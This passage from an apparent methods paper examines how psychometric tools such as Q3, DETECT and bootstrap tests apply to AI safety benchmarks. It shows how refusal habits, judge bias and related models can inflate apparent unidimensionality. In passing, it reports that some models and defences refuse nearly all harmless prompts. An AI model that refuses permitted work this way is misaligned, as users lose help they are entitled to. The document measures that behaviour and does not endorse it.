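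The pattern of Q3 values across many pairs is more informative than any single value. Paraphrased prompts should produce a few very high values and leave the rest of the category near zero, whereas a trait specific to the category should moderately raise the values for most of its pairs. Reading the prompts also helps distinguish the two, as does deleting one prompt from each suspected pair and refitting the model. If the remaining prompts in the category still have raised Q3 values, paraphrasing is not the whole explanation.

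### Why Q3 is slightly negative when one trait is enough

If a single trait explains the responses, the residuals should be uncorrelated and Q3 should average zero. In practice the average tends to be slightly negative, because the analyst estimates each test-taker's θ from the same responses used to compute the residuals.

An extreme case is a benchmark of two prompts, fitted with the Rasch model, using the θ that makes each test-taker's responses most likely. If a test-taker responds safely to one prompt and not the other, the predicted number of safe responses at that θ is exactly 1. The two residuals therefore sum to zero, so if one is 0.4, the other is −0.4. The same holds for every test-taker, so Q3 is −1 whatever the prompts measure.

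With n prompts, each test-taker's residuals still add up to zero. Suppose they all have variance 1 and every pair correlates at r. The variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)r, and since the sum is always zero, so is its variance. Hence

r = −1/(n − 1)

In the 2PL, the residuals sum to zero after weighting by the discriminations, and the result is only approximate. The bias is about −0.003 for 315 prompts, which is too small to matter, but −0.11 for a category of ten prompts fitted on its own, which is enough to hide a moderate dependence.

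For the 12-item example in R Documentation, the formula gives −0.091. The average Q3 was −0.085 when one function used a point estimate of θ for each person, and −0.055 when another averaged over the plausible values of θ. The size of the bias therefore depends on how the analyst handles θ.

Yen's own remedy is to add 1/(n − 1) to each value, according to *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* in the manual for Winsteps, a Rasch analysis program. The adjusted Q3 instead subtracts the average Q3 of all item pairs from each value. Christensen and colleagues recommend judging values against this average because the range that chance alone produces then depends less on the number of items.

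Leaving the pair out when estimating θ replaces the negative bias with a positive one, because the estimate still contains error, which affects the predictions for both items in the same direction. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies IRT to the criteria in scoring rubrics, computes residual correlations this way and compares them with correlations from data simulated from the fitted model. The simulated correlations contain the same bias but no real dependence.

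### What share of the residual a category explains

A Q3 of 0.2 within a category has a simple reading if a category trait is the cause. Scale each prompt's residual to variance 1, and let a factor g, common to the category, account for a share s of that variance:

zᵢ = √s × g + √(1 − s) × eᵢ

The factor g has variance 1, and the remainders eᵢ are unrelated to g and to one another. For two prompts in the same category, the only part in common is √s × g, so

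Q3ᵢⱼ = √s × √s = s

A Q3 of 0.2 would mean that the category factor explains about a fifth of the variance that the main trait leaves unexplained. If this share differs between prompts, the expected Q3 for prompts i and j is √(sᵢsⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are their shares.

The Winsteps manual instead squares the correlation. It treats two items with a residual correlation of 0.40 as sharing only 16% of their residual variance, and advises concern only at around 0.7. The square is the share of one item's residual variance that the other item can predict. If a factor accounts for 40% of the residual variance of both items, either one can predict only 16% of the other's, because each is a noisy indicator of the factor. The square is a sensible guide for finding redundant prompts, but the unsquared value is the right one for judging how much a category trait matters, and by that measure 0.40 is large.

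The share s is a share of the variance of zeros and ones, most of which is chance, so even a substantial category trait gives a modest s. Suppose that among models with the same θ, a hypothetical weapons trait shifts the log-odds of a safe response with a standard deviation of 1. A shift of one standard deviation moves a model's safe rate on a typical prompt from 50% to 73%. The expected Q3 is about 0.17 if the prompts have an average safe rate of 50%, but only about 0.06 if the average is 95%. Low Q3 values are therefore weaker evidence against category traits on a benchmark that most models handle safely than on a harder one.

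### Comparing pairs within and between categories

With 61 independent test-takers and no real dependence, the standard error of a single Q3 is about 0.13, so a true value of 0.06 would be undetectable in any one pair. Averages over many pairs are much more precise, so the analyst can compare the average Q3 of pairs whose prompts share a category with that of pairs whose prompts don't. The within-category average should be higher if the categories measure separate traits. If one trait suffices, both averages should be close to −1/(n − 1).

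The comparison also corrects for a second effect of estimating θ. When the categories have traits of their own, the estimated θ blends these traits and absorbs some of each. This lowers Q3 within categories and makes it negative between categories. The table shows the expected values for invented benchmarks with 20 prompts per category, assuming equal discriminations and an unrelated factor in each category that accounts for a fifth of the residual variance.

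| Number of categories (invented) | Within-category Q3 | Between-category Q3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

With only two categories, the within-category average is less than half the true share of 0.2. The difference stays close to 0.2 throughout, so it is the better estimate of s. The negative values are to be expected. Habing and Roussos (2003), in *On the Need for Negative Local Item Dependence*, proved that negative dependence must occur when a single score summarises responses from a broad class of models with several traits. An analyst who looks only for large positive values of Q3 therefore misses evidence of several traits.

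Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, using 539 poll questions from 47 online teaching sessions. Questions from the same session were the most likely to depend on one another because they shared a speaker and a subject. The median Q3 was −0.003, and Q3 was not inflated for pairs from the same session. The study had 2,373 students, and although the median student answered only 36 questions, this is far more data than any safety benchmark can get from a few dozen models.

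Averaging over many pairs can partly make up for that deficit. Eighteen categories of 20 prompts give 3,420 within-category pairs. If the residuals are unrelated, the errors in those pairs largely cancel, and the standard error falls from 0.13 for one pair to about 0.002 for the average. If the 61 rows carry only as much information as 16 separate models, the standard error of the average is still only about 0.004. To test significance, an analyst can shuffle the category labels among the prompts many times and see how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. A difference of 0.01 could pass that test, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance.

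An overall average can also hide one unusual category. If weapons prompts had a share of 0.3 and the other 17 categories had none, the within-category average would rise by less than 0.02. Each category therefore needs its own average, and 190 pairs are enough to estimate it to within about 0.01 or 0.02.

Near copies distort the comparison because they usually fall in the same category. Five paraphrased pairs, each with a Q3 of 0.8, would raise the average of a 20-prompt category by 0.02 but hardly change its median, so the median is a useful second check. In benchmarks like MultiJail, where a prompt can have several tags, the analyst also has to decide whether two prompts that share one tag out of three count as being in the same category.

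### DETECT and other conditional-covariance methods

Psychometricians also find a similar contrast without fitting an IRT curve, by grouping test-takers by score and measuring how two items covary within each group. Stout, Habing and colleagues describe three procedures based on these conditional covariances in *Conditional Covariance-Based Nonparametric Multidimensionality Assessment*. In their account, two items from the same cluster covary positively when the total score is held fixed, and two from different clusters covary negatively, which matches the table above.

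One of the procedures, DETECT, turns this into an index. It takes a proposed division of the items into clusters, adds the conditional covariance of every pair in the same cluster, subtracts that of every pair in different clusters, and divides by the number of pairs:

D = 100 × (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ δᵢⱼ cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | θ), summed over pairs i < j

The sign δᵢⱼ is +1 for items in the same cluster and −1 otherwise. In practice the analyst first subtracts the average covariance of all pairs, just as the adjusted Q3 subtracts the average correlation. Zhang and Stout (1999), in *The theoretical detect index of dimensionality*, proved that when each item measures mainly one of the dimensions, the index is highest when the items are divided into the correct clusters. A computer can therefore search for the clusters instead of taking them from the test's designers.

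Stout and colleagues applied DETECT to three sittings of the Law School Admission Test. In the analytical reasoning section, where several questions follow each passage, the best division of the questions matched the four passages exactly in every sitting, and the index was close to 1. In the logical reasoning section, where most questions stand alone, the index was between 0.06 and 0.12, which they considered very nearly unidimensional. In one reading section, DETECT found three clusters for four passages because the two science passages merged. They call the passage effects "nuisance" dimensions, although questions about a shared text could also count as response dependence. The distinction depends partly on how many items are involved and whether anyone cares about what they share.

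A safety benchmark already has categories, so the analyst can compute the index for those categories instead of searching for a division of the items. A search would always find some division that fits the noise. *Confirmatory DETECT and polyDETECT Analysis*, the documentation for an R function that computes the index for a given division, lists values below 0.20 as essentially unidimensional and values above 1.00 as strongly multidimensional.

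Small samples and high safe rates make those bands hard to apply to safety data. The law school analyses used 5,000 or 6,000 people, enough to fill each score group. With 61 test-takers spread over hundreds of possible scores, most groups would have one member or none, so the analyst has to smooth across neighbouring scores. DETECT also uses covariances, which shrink as safe rates approach 100%. In the invented benchmark with 18 categories and a share of 0.2, the index would be about 0.5 if every prompt had a safe rate of 50%, which is in the band for moderate multidimensionality. With the same share and a safe rate of 95%, the index would be about 0.1, which is in the band for essential unidimensionality.

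## What the 0.2 threshold for Q3 means

Analysts most commonly treat a pair of items as violating local independence if its Q3 is above 0.2, and Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold for MultiJail. Psychometricians mostly apply this threshold to tests taken by hundreds or thousands of people. With a few dozen models, thousands of pairs exceed 0.2 by chance alone.

### Where the number came from

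Yen's 1984 proposal was a significance test. According to Christensen and colleagues, she argued that Q3 has a known distribution if the IRT model is correct, and proposed getting p-values from Fisher's z-transform:

z = ½ ln((1 + Q3) / (1 − Q3))

If the true correlation is zero, z is roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of test-takers. The same Q3 is therefore stronger evidence in a larger sample. A Q3 of 0.2 is more than six standard deviations from zero with 1,000 test-takers, but only about one and a half with 61.

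In a 1997 paper, Chen and Thissen described the fixed threshold as other analysts' practice, writing that "it is more common to use a uniform critical value" of 0.2 for the absolute value of Q3. They also showed that under the Rasch model, Q3 has a bell-shaped distribution that departs from the normal, especially in the tails, which matter most for p-values.

Later authors treat this remark as a recommendation. Christensen and colleagues quote the sentence but elsewhere call 0.2 the value that Chen and Thissen proposed. The documentation for the R function *yens_q3* also cites Chen and Thissen for flagging item pairs above a critical value.

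Others credit Yen with the threshold. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a questionnaire on nicotine dependence, attributes the 0.20 flag to Yen and Fitzpatrick. According to the Winsteps manual, a 1993 article by Yen mentions values of +0.2 or higher as a sign of potentially problematic pairs. Crediting her later work may therefore be fair, but the threshold doesn't match the p-values she proposed in 1984.

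Christensen and colleagues also found published cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, often given without a source. The choice of cut-off can change the conclusion. The nicotine questionnaire passed with a highest Q3 of 0.196. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, reports values up to 0.26 and concludes that local independence holds. Makransky and Bilenberg treated the same value as a violation in their study of a rating scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

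### Simulated tests with no dependence

To find out how large Q3 gets by chance, Christensen and colleagues simulated tests that fit the Rasch model perfectly. They varied the number of items (10, 15 or 20), the number of people (200 to 1,000, in steps of 50), the number of answer categories (two or four), and whether the average person's ability matched the average item's difficulty or was well above it. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each of the 204 combinations. They recorded the largest Q3 in each dataset and took the 95th percentile of these maxima as the critical value, since only 5% of tests without dependence would exceed it.

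The critical value fell with more people and rose with more items. Ten items make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and the largest of 190 values tends to be larger than the largest of 45. But the critical value also rose for a single pair chosen in advance, probably because the negative bias in Q3 shrinks as items are added. Q3 averages about −0.11 with ten items and −0.05 with twenty, so its whole distribution moves up. Christensen and colleagues concluded that no single critical value suits all cases.

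They recommend a statistic based on a suggestion by Marais, which subtracts the average Q3 of all pairs from the largest one:

Q3* = Q3max − Q3mean

This is the largest adjusted Q3 in the test. Its critical value depends less on the number of items, though it still falls as the sample grows. In the conditions they simulated, Christensen and colleagues considered a Q3 value more than 0.2 above the average a sign of dependence, and a value more than 0.3 above it unlikely for independent items.

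This guideline has better support than the older rule, and it can give a different result on a short test. With ten items and an average of −0.11, a pair at 0.15 passes the older rule, but this guideline flags it because it is 0.26 above the average. With 315 prompts, the expected average is −0.003, so the two rules are practically the same.

The simulations contained no dependent items, so they show how often a threshold wrongly flags independent items but not how often it misses dependent ones. Christensen and colleagues also did not propose 0.2 as a universal threshold for the adjusted statistic. *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, a software guide, leaves the threshold to the analyst for this reason.

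### The parametric bootstrap

An analyst can avoid borrowing a threshold by simulating the test at hand. The procedure, called a parametric bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Fit the one-trait model to the real responses.
2. Use the fitted item and person parameters to generate a new response matrix of the same size. The responses in it are locally independent by construction.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated responses, compute Q3 for every pair, and record the statistic of interest, such as the largest value.
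4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then see how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Christensen and colleagues did this for the ADHD scale, using teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity and impulsivity. The largest Q3, 0.34, was between "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn". The next largest, 0.26, was between "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively". A child in a classroom usually has to leave their seat before running about, so this pair resembles the walking questions in the previous section. The average Q3 over all 36 pairs was −0.12. The table compares the real values with those from 10,000 simulated datasets.

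| Statistic | Real value | Simulated 95th percentile | Simulated 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Q3 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Largest Q3 minus the average | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Q3 of "leaves seat" and "runs about", if chosen in advance | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The largest Q3 is far beyond what chance produces, whether or not the analyst subtracts the average. The old threshold of 0.2 happens to be almost right for the raw maximum, but it is too low for the adjusted maximum, which exceeds 0.2 in more than 5% of datasets with no dependence. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would flag five pairs in these data, 0.3 would flag one and 0.7 would flag none.

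The last row has a much lower critical value because it applies to a single pair that the analyst chose before seeing the data. For that pair, a Q3 of 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level. An analyst who instead picks the largest Q3 from 36 pairs is more likely to find a high value by chance, so the critical value must be higher.

Finch and Jeffers, in *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016), call 0.2 arbitrary and propose a test based on permuting the data. Christensen and colleagues report that this test controls false alarms well and detects more real dependence than the 0.2 rule. They would still prefer statistics with a known distribution, and think analysts keep using Q3 with arbitrary cut-offs because common software lacks the alternatives. One alternative, from Chen and Thissen, takes each pair of items and compares the observed counts in a two-by-two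 table with those the fitted model predicts, using a chi-squared distribution. That approximation needs reasonably large expected counts, which a few dozen models with high safe rates don't provide.

### What chance produces with 61 test-takers

Christensen and colleagues simulated tests with at most 20 items and at least 200 test-takers. MultiJail is far outside that range, with 315 prompts per language and 61 test-takers. Fisher's transform gives a rough idea of the Q3 values to expect if one trait explains everything.

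A Q3 of 0.2 corresponds to z = ½ ln(1.2/0.8) = 0.203. The standard deviation of z is 1/√58 = 0.131, so the threshold is 0.203/0.131 = 1.54 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable exceeds that value 6.1% of the time. With 315 × 314/2 = 49,455 pairs, the expected number above 0.2 is about 3,000. Also counting values below −0.2, as in Chen and Thissen's version, doubles the expected number to about 6,000.

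The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of test-takers, always with 315 prompts and no real dependence.

| Independent test-takers | Chance that one pair exceeds 0.2 | Expected pairs above 0.2 | Typical largest Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23% | 11,500 | 0.8 |
| 61 | 6% | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 110 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.0003% | fewer than 1 | 0.2 |

With 61 test-takers, even a Q3 of 0.5 is unremarkable if the analyst found it by searching all the pairs of items. The 0.2 threshold works as a test of the largest Q3 only when there are around 500 test-takers. With thousands, it is much higher than necessary.

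The calculation assumes that the true correlations are zero, which ignores the tiny bias of −0.003. An expected count is the sum of the individual probabilities, so the pairs don't have to be independent of one another. The calculation also assumes that the test-takers are independent, but MultiJail's 61 configurations come from only 16 models. If all the configurations of a model gave identical responses, the first row of the table would be closer to the truth than the second.

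Fisher's transform also assumes roughly normal data, whereas each residual comes from a 0 or a 1. Suppose 61 models all have the same θ, and three of them fail each of two prompts. If no model fails both, Q3 is −0.05. If one model fails both, Q3 is 0.30, which is above the 0.2 threshold. An overlap like this would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

When models differ widely in θ, some may be almost certain to refuse both prompts in a pair. Their residuals are near zero, so they hardly affect the correlation. If half of the 61 models were like this, the other half would determine Q3, and again about 14% of pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance. The figure of 3,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a benchmark with high safe rates.

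So many false alarms would make a real category trait hard to find. Suppose the 20 weapons prompts in a 315-prompt benchmark have a true Q3 of 0.2 with one another, and all other pairs have a true Q3 of zero. About half of the 190 weapons pairs would exceed the threshold, along with about 3,000 other pairs, so only about 3% of the flagged pairs would be real. An evaluator who deleted one prompt from every flagged pair would lose much of the benchmark, mostly because of false alarms.

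In the previous section, a Q3 of 0.2 instead meant that a category factor explains about a fifth of the residual variance. This meaning concerns the size of the effect and holds for any number of test-takers. An evaluator with thousands of models could sensibly use 0.2 to ignore real but small dependence. With 61 models, a single pair's Q3 is too noisy for the threshold to separate large effects from small ones.

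A parametric bootstrap can replace the normal approximation, because it generates zeros and ones with the right safe rates. If the simulation generates 61 independent rows but the real table contains several settings of each model, the simulated Q3 values will vary too little and the critical value will be too low. Keeping one setting per model avoids this. The simulation also treats the fitted item parameters as true, even though a few dozen models give poor estimates of 315 discriminations. The analyst can repeat the bootstrap with a stronger prior on the discriminations to see whether the critical value changes much.

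### Why an average needs its own threshold

Some studies average Q3 over all pairs of items. Comparing that average with 0.2 is almost meaningless, because the average is close to zero whether the benchmark measures one trait or several.

The previous section showed that if each test-taker's residuals add up to zero and every pair has the same Q3, that value is −1/(n − 1). When the pairs differ, the same argument shows that their average is −1/(n − 1), so if some are strongly positive, others have to be negative. The invented benchmark with two categories of 20 prompts had a Q3 of 0.09 within categories and −0.14 between them. Its overall average is −0.03, the same as for a 40-prompt benchmark with a single trait. With the 2PL the result is only approximate, but the average still stays close to −1/(n − 1).

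*Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, a study of a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, reports a mean Q3 of −0.016, close to the −0.019 that the formula gives. But the adjusted Q3 between an item about numbness at rest and one about numbness during activity was 0.703, and four other pairs were above 0.5.

Averaging the absolute values of Q3 prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but the average is then mostly noise. With 61 independent test-takers and no dependence between prompts, it is about 0.10. In a benchmark with 18 categories of 20 prompts, only about 5% of pairs are within a category. If each category has its own trait explaining a fifth of the residual variance, the average rises only to about 0.11, still well below 0.2.

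The average Q3 over within-category pairs is informative, but 0.2 is the wrong threshold for it too. In that 18-category benchmark, the average would be 0.19, which is just under 0.2 but more than 40 standard errors above zero, even with only 16 independent test-takers. An analyst who applied the rule for single pairs to this average would accept local independence despite overwhelming evidence against it.

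### Reporting more than the average

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 in more detail for five capability benchmarks, with data from thousands of models on a public leaderboard. Besides the mean Q3, it gives the 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 and the shares of pairs above 0.2 and 0.3. The last row below shows what Fisher's transform predicts for 61 independent test-takers and 315 prompts with no dependence between them, and is not from the paper.

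| Benchmark | Models | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile, adjusted | Above 0.2, adjusted | Above 0.3, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 3,747 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Chance alone | 61 | −0.003 | 0.30 | 6% | 0.9% |

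The paper takes the near-zero means as a sign that local independence holds reasonably well for each benchmark as a whole, but this is weak evidence because the means would be near zero anyway. The percentiles and shares are better evidence, because they show that strongly dependent pairs are rare. They also show a difference between benchmarks that can't be seen in the means. The share of pairs above 0.2 is about ten times as high for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, as for GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

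Chance could account for some of the pairs above 0.2 because many models on the leaderboard are related. The ARC data, for example, include 321 models from the Mixtral family. With thousands of independent models, chance would put practically no pairs above 0.2, so even these small shares would reflect real dependence. If the TruthfulQA models carried only as much information as about 100 independent ones, chance could put 2% of pairs above 0.2 but only 0.1% above 0.3. The actual share above 0.3 is six times that, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

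The chance row has larger tails than any of the five benchmarks. In a safety study with 61 test-takers, 6% of pairs could therefore exceed 0.2 by chance alone, whereas the same share in one of these leaderboard datasets would suggest a serious problem.

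## How refusal can make separate categories look like one dimension

Refusing is the safe response to almost every prompt in a safety benchmark. Anything that makes a model refuse more often, or makes its answers look more like refusals to the judge, therefore raises the share of its answers judged safe in every category. The category rates then correlate, and factor analysis finds one large dimension, even if a model's skill at recognising weapons requests is unrelated to its skill at recognising fraud. This can happen in several ways, and a check that detects one can miss the others.

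### A few permissive models

In an invented pool of 61 models, 53 fail about 3% of the prompts in each of 18 categories, and the other eight fail about 28%. Within each group, a model's failure rate in a category differs from the group average only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A model that does badly on weapons is therefore no more likely than others in its group to do badly on fraud.

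With a share p = 8/61 of permissive models and a gap d = 0.25, the difference between the groups adds this much variance to every category:

p(1 − p)d² = 0.131 × 0.869 × 0.25² = 0.0071

The noise adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to each category's variance, bringing it to 0.0075. Only the other 0.0071 is common to all 18 categories, so any two of them correlate at 0.0071/0.0075, or 0.95. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 17 × 0.95, or about 17 out of 18. Without the eight permissive models, the correlation is zero.

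Much smaller differences have a similar effect, as the table shows for the same invented pool.

| Permissive models (of 61) | Extra failures | Correlation between categories | First eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 points | 0.95 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 25 points | 0.72 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 5 points | 0.42 | 8.1 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 1.0 |

Two groups always produce a single dimension, whatever separates them. If the permissive models' failure rate were 40 points higher on fraud but only 5 points higher on self-harm, the loadings would change, but there would still be one factor. That factor accurately describes the gap between the groups but is useless for ranking the 53 ordinary models, the ones most evaluators want to compare.

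MultiJail has a group like this. Zhang and colleagues found that eight configurations of xAI's Grok that answer without reasoning first gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English prompts, compared with 10.0% for the eight that reason first. Outside the Grok family, no configuration gave unsafe answers to more than 11.8% of prompts across all ten languages.

An analyst can check for this by repeating the factor analysis without the permissive models. Some drop in the correlations is normal, because removing the worst models also removes real variation. But if one normally distributed trait drove all the category rates linearly, removing the lowest eight of 61 models would cut the trait's variance by only a third, and a correlation of 0.95 would fall to 0.93. A fall to near zero means that the apparent dimension was only the difference between the permissive models and the rest.

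Clinical researchers have a similar problem when a population includes both people who have a condition and people who don't. *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs* describes mixture models in which a trait such as depression applies to only part of the population. One version gives each person two correlated latent variables, one of which is susceptibility to the condition. A mixture model would suit a pool of language models that includes a permissive group, but eight language models are too few to estimate it well.

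### Blanket refusal as a response style

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. This tendency, called acquiescence, is a response style, which is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that acquiescence raises the correlations among all of a test's items and should produce a component on which every item loads positively. A general trait would produce the same pattern.

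*Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* (Kam, 2019) measured the effect of careless answering on a personality questionnaire with six expected factors. Of 436 students, 59 (14%) failed most of the items that told them which answer to choose. When their answers were included, one of the six factors did not appear, and the correlations between different traits were higher. Permissive models make up about the same share of the invented pool. The comparison with refusal is loose, because some careless people answer at random, which tends to lower correlations.

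A model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Refusing only some prompts regardless of content is enough to make separate categories look like one dimension. In another invented pool, each model refuses some prompts this way and assesses the remaining share, v, for harm. It mistakes a share u of the harmful prompts it assesses for safe ones and answers them, and u differs by category. Its unsafe rate in a category is v × u.

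Suppose v averages 0.5 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and u averages 0.2 in every category, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 18 values of u are unrelated to one another and to v. The covariance between two categories is then the variance of v times the squared average of u:

0.2² × 0.2² = 0.0016

The variance of each category is

(0.5² + 0.2²)(0.2² + 0.05²) − (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.0023

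If chance error is negligible, the categories correlate at 0.69. The first eigenvalue is 12.7 and the others are 0.31 each. Factor analysis would correctly find one dominant dimension, but that dimension is the habit of refusing. It is not a general skill at recognising harm, because this pool has 18 unrelated skills.

Questionnaire designers guard against acquiescence by wording about half of the items so that agreement indicates less of the trait. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this balance necessary for separating what people believe from how readily they agree. Careless answering also shows most in the reversed items. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, compared results with and without careless respondents on a 36-item scale given to 1,112 students. All six reversed items were among the ten whose statistics changed most.

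In a safety benchmark, harmless prompts serve as reversed items, because refusing them is the wrong response. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* describes a 450-item benchmark that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. In the invented pool, a model would answer a share v of the harmless prompts. Dividing its unsafe rates by v would recover u for each category, and the correlations between categories would disappear.

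Real models are unlikely to behave this simply, because they may refuse out of habit more often when a prompt sounds dangerous. Statistical corrections for response style have also worked poorly in survey research, as the title of *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* indicates. It is safer to report refusals of harmless prompts as a separate score than to use them to adjust the main score.

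There is good reason to suspect that real models have such a habit. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that in earlier benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. Models with similar safety scores can also differ in this habit. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defences that were equally safe on HarmBench, and found that one refused almost every harmless prompt while the other refused them about as often as the undefended model.

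### One judge for every category

Survey researchers worry about common method bias, a correlation between two measurements that arises because the same rater or procedure produced both. In a popular test for it, used in *Big-five personality traits and depression*, researchers factor-analyse all the items together and treat a single factor that explains most of the variance as a warning sign. Researchers who study safety benchmarks may read the same result as evidence that safety is one trait.

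The judge is an obvious source of such bias. On MultiJail, GPT-5.2 judged every category against a single policy text. If a judge is equally lenient towards every model, the correlations don't change. They rise if it scores some models more favourably because of their style of answering, since a model's style is usually similar across categories. Suppose the models' true rates are uncorrelated between categories, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each. Suppose also that the judge's bias shifts each model's rate by the same amount in every category, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.02 across models. The measured rates in any two categories then correlate at 0.5, and the first eigenvalue is 9.5.

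*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether judges respond to features that often accompany safe responses, such as an apology or an offer to help with something else. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which summarises the results, apologetic language could shift judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. The effect may be smaller on a numerical grade than on a choice between two answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that judges also often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

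Changing the judge on MultiJail affected some models more than others. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet regraded the answers, the unsafe rate rose by 3.8 points for a Grok configuration, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for DeepSeek's model. Those differences are as large as the bonuses in the invented example, but they don't show whether each model's rate rose equally in every category.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this kind of bias by measuring each trait with at least two methods, then comparing correlations within a method with correlations across methods. On a safety benchmark, this means correlating weapons scores from one judge with fraud scores from another. In the invented example, the correlation falls from 0.5 to zero if the judges' biases are unrelated, but stays at 0.5 if both judges reward apologies equally. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026),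 in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, warn that agreement between judges is not evidence of validity. In five public datasets, predictors given only the surface form of answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

A second judge matters most when scoring harmful compliance. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges' results correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but at only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Borderline answers caused much of the disagreement over harmful compliance.

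A shared scoring method can also add a dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks and named the third factor "contextual harm". AdvBench and Health-ORSC formed this factor, and they were the only two benchmarks scored by string matching. The factor may therefore reflect the scoring method as well as the content. Rescoring both benchmarks with a model as judge would help separate the two.

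Prompts with several tags, like those in MultiJail, also raise the correlations between categories. If two categories have n₁ and n₂ equally variable, unrelated prompts, and k prompts belong to both, their averages correlate at

k / √(n₁n₂)

Two categories of 20 prompts each would correlate at 0.25 if they shared five prompts. If a category had only five prompts and all of them also belonged to a category of 20, the correlation would be 0.5. Assigning each prompt to only one category removes the part of the correlation that comes from shared prompts.

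### Several rows from one model

How much less evidence the 61 MultiJail configurations hold than 61 separate models depends on how alike the settings of each model are. Zhang and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.997 for θ, meaning that almost all of the variance in θ lies between models and almost none between settings of the same model. The usual formula for the effective sample size, with N rows, an average of m rows per model and an intraclass correlation ρ, is

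N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 61 / (1 + 2.8 × 0.997) = 16

Individual responses vary more between settings. The median agreement between settings of the same model was 0.59 (Fleiss' κ). Using this value in place of ρ gives an effective sample size of about 23.

Near-copies make chance correlations look statistically significant, although they don't raise correlations on average. A correlation of 0.3 between two categories has a p-value of about 0.02 with 61 independent models and 0.26 with 16. The same problem affects eigenvalues. With 18 unrelated categories, chance alone would produce a first eigenvalue of about 2.2 with 61 independent models and between 3.5 and 4 with 16.

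Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model with one row per model, and the 16 base models ranked almost exactly as they had in the full analysis (rank correlation 0.993). This supports the rankings, but they did not repeat the factor analysis, so it doesn't show whether the eigenvalue ratio would stay the same.

Removing the copies would not solve the problem of permissive models either. The eight non-reasoning Grok configurations come from two models, and two permissive models out of 16 is about the same share as eight out of 61. With the gap and noise of the invented pool, the categories would still correlate at 0.94, and the whole dimension would depend on two models from one developer.

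Even different models may be related. Stewart and colleagues point out that models from the same developer share training pipelines, and 32 of their 81 models come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two differently named models that differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of responses, less than either model's responses differed between repeated runs, so both names probably led to the same model. An analyst can allow for such relationships by resampling whole developers instead of single models and checking how much the eigenvalues change.

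### When nearly every model refuses

Refusal creates a common dimension only if models differ in how much they refuse. If nearly all of them refuse nearly everything, their results vary little, and noise can hide a real common trait. Stewart and colleagues excluded three of the HELM Safety datasets from their analysis because almost every model passed almost every prompt. Average pass rates on those datasets were between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench.

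A high safe rate can greatly weaken the correlations between categories. In a hypothetical benchmark with 20 prompts per category and one response per prompt, a single trait shifts the log-odds of a safe response in every category, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. Two categories correlate at about 0.52 if the average safe rate is 67%, but at only about 0.14 if it is 97%, although the trait varies just as much. With 18 categories and 61 models, the eigenvalue ratio would be around 10 at the lower safe rate and around 2 at the higher one. A researcher using a cut-off of 3 would therefore reject a single dimension at the higher safe rate, even though the same trait affects every category and no other trait is involved.

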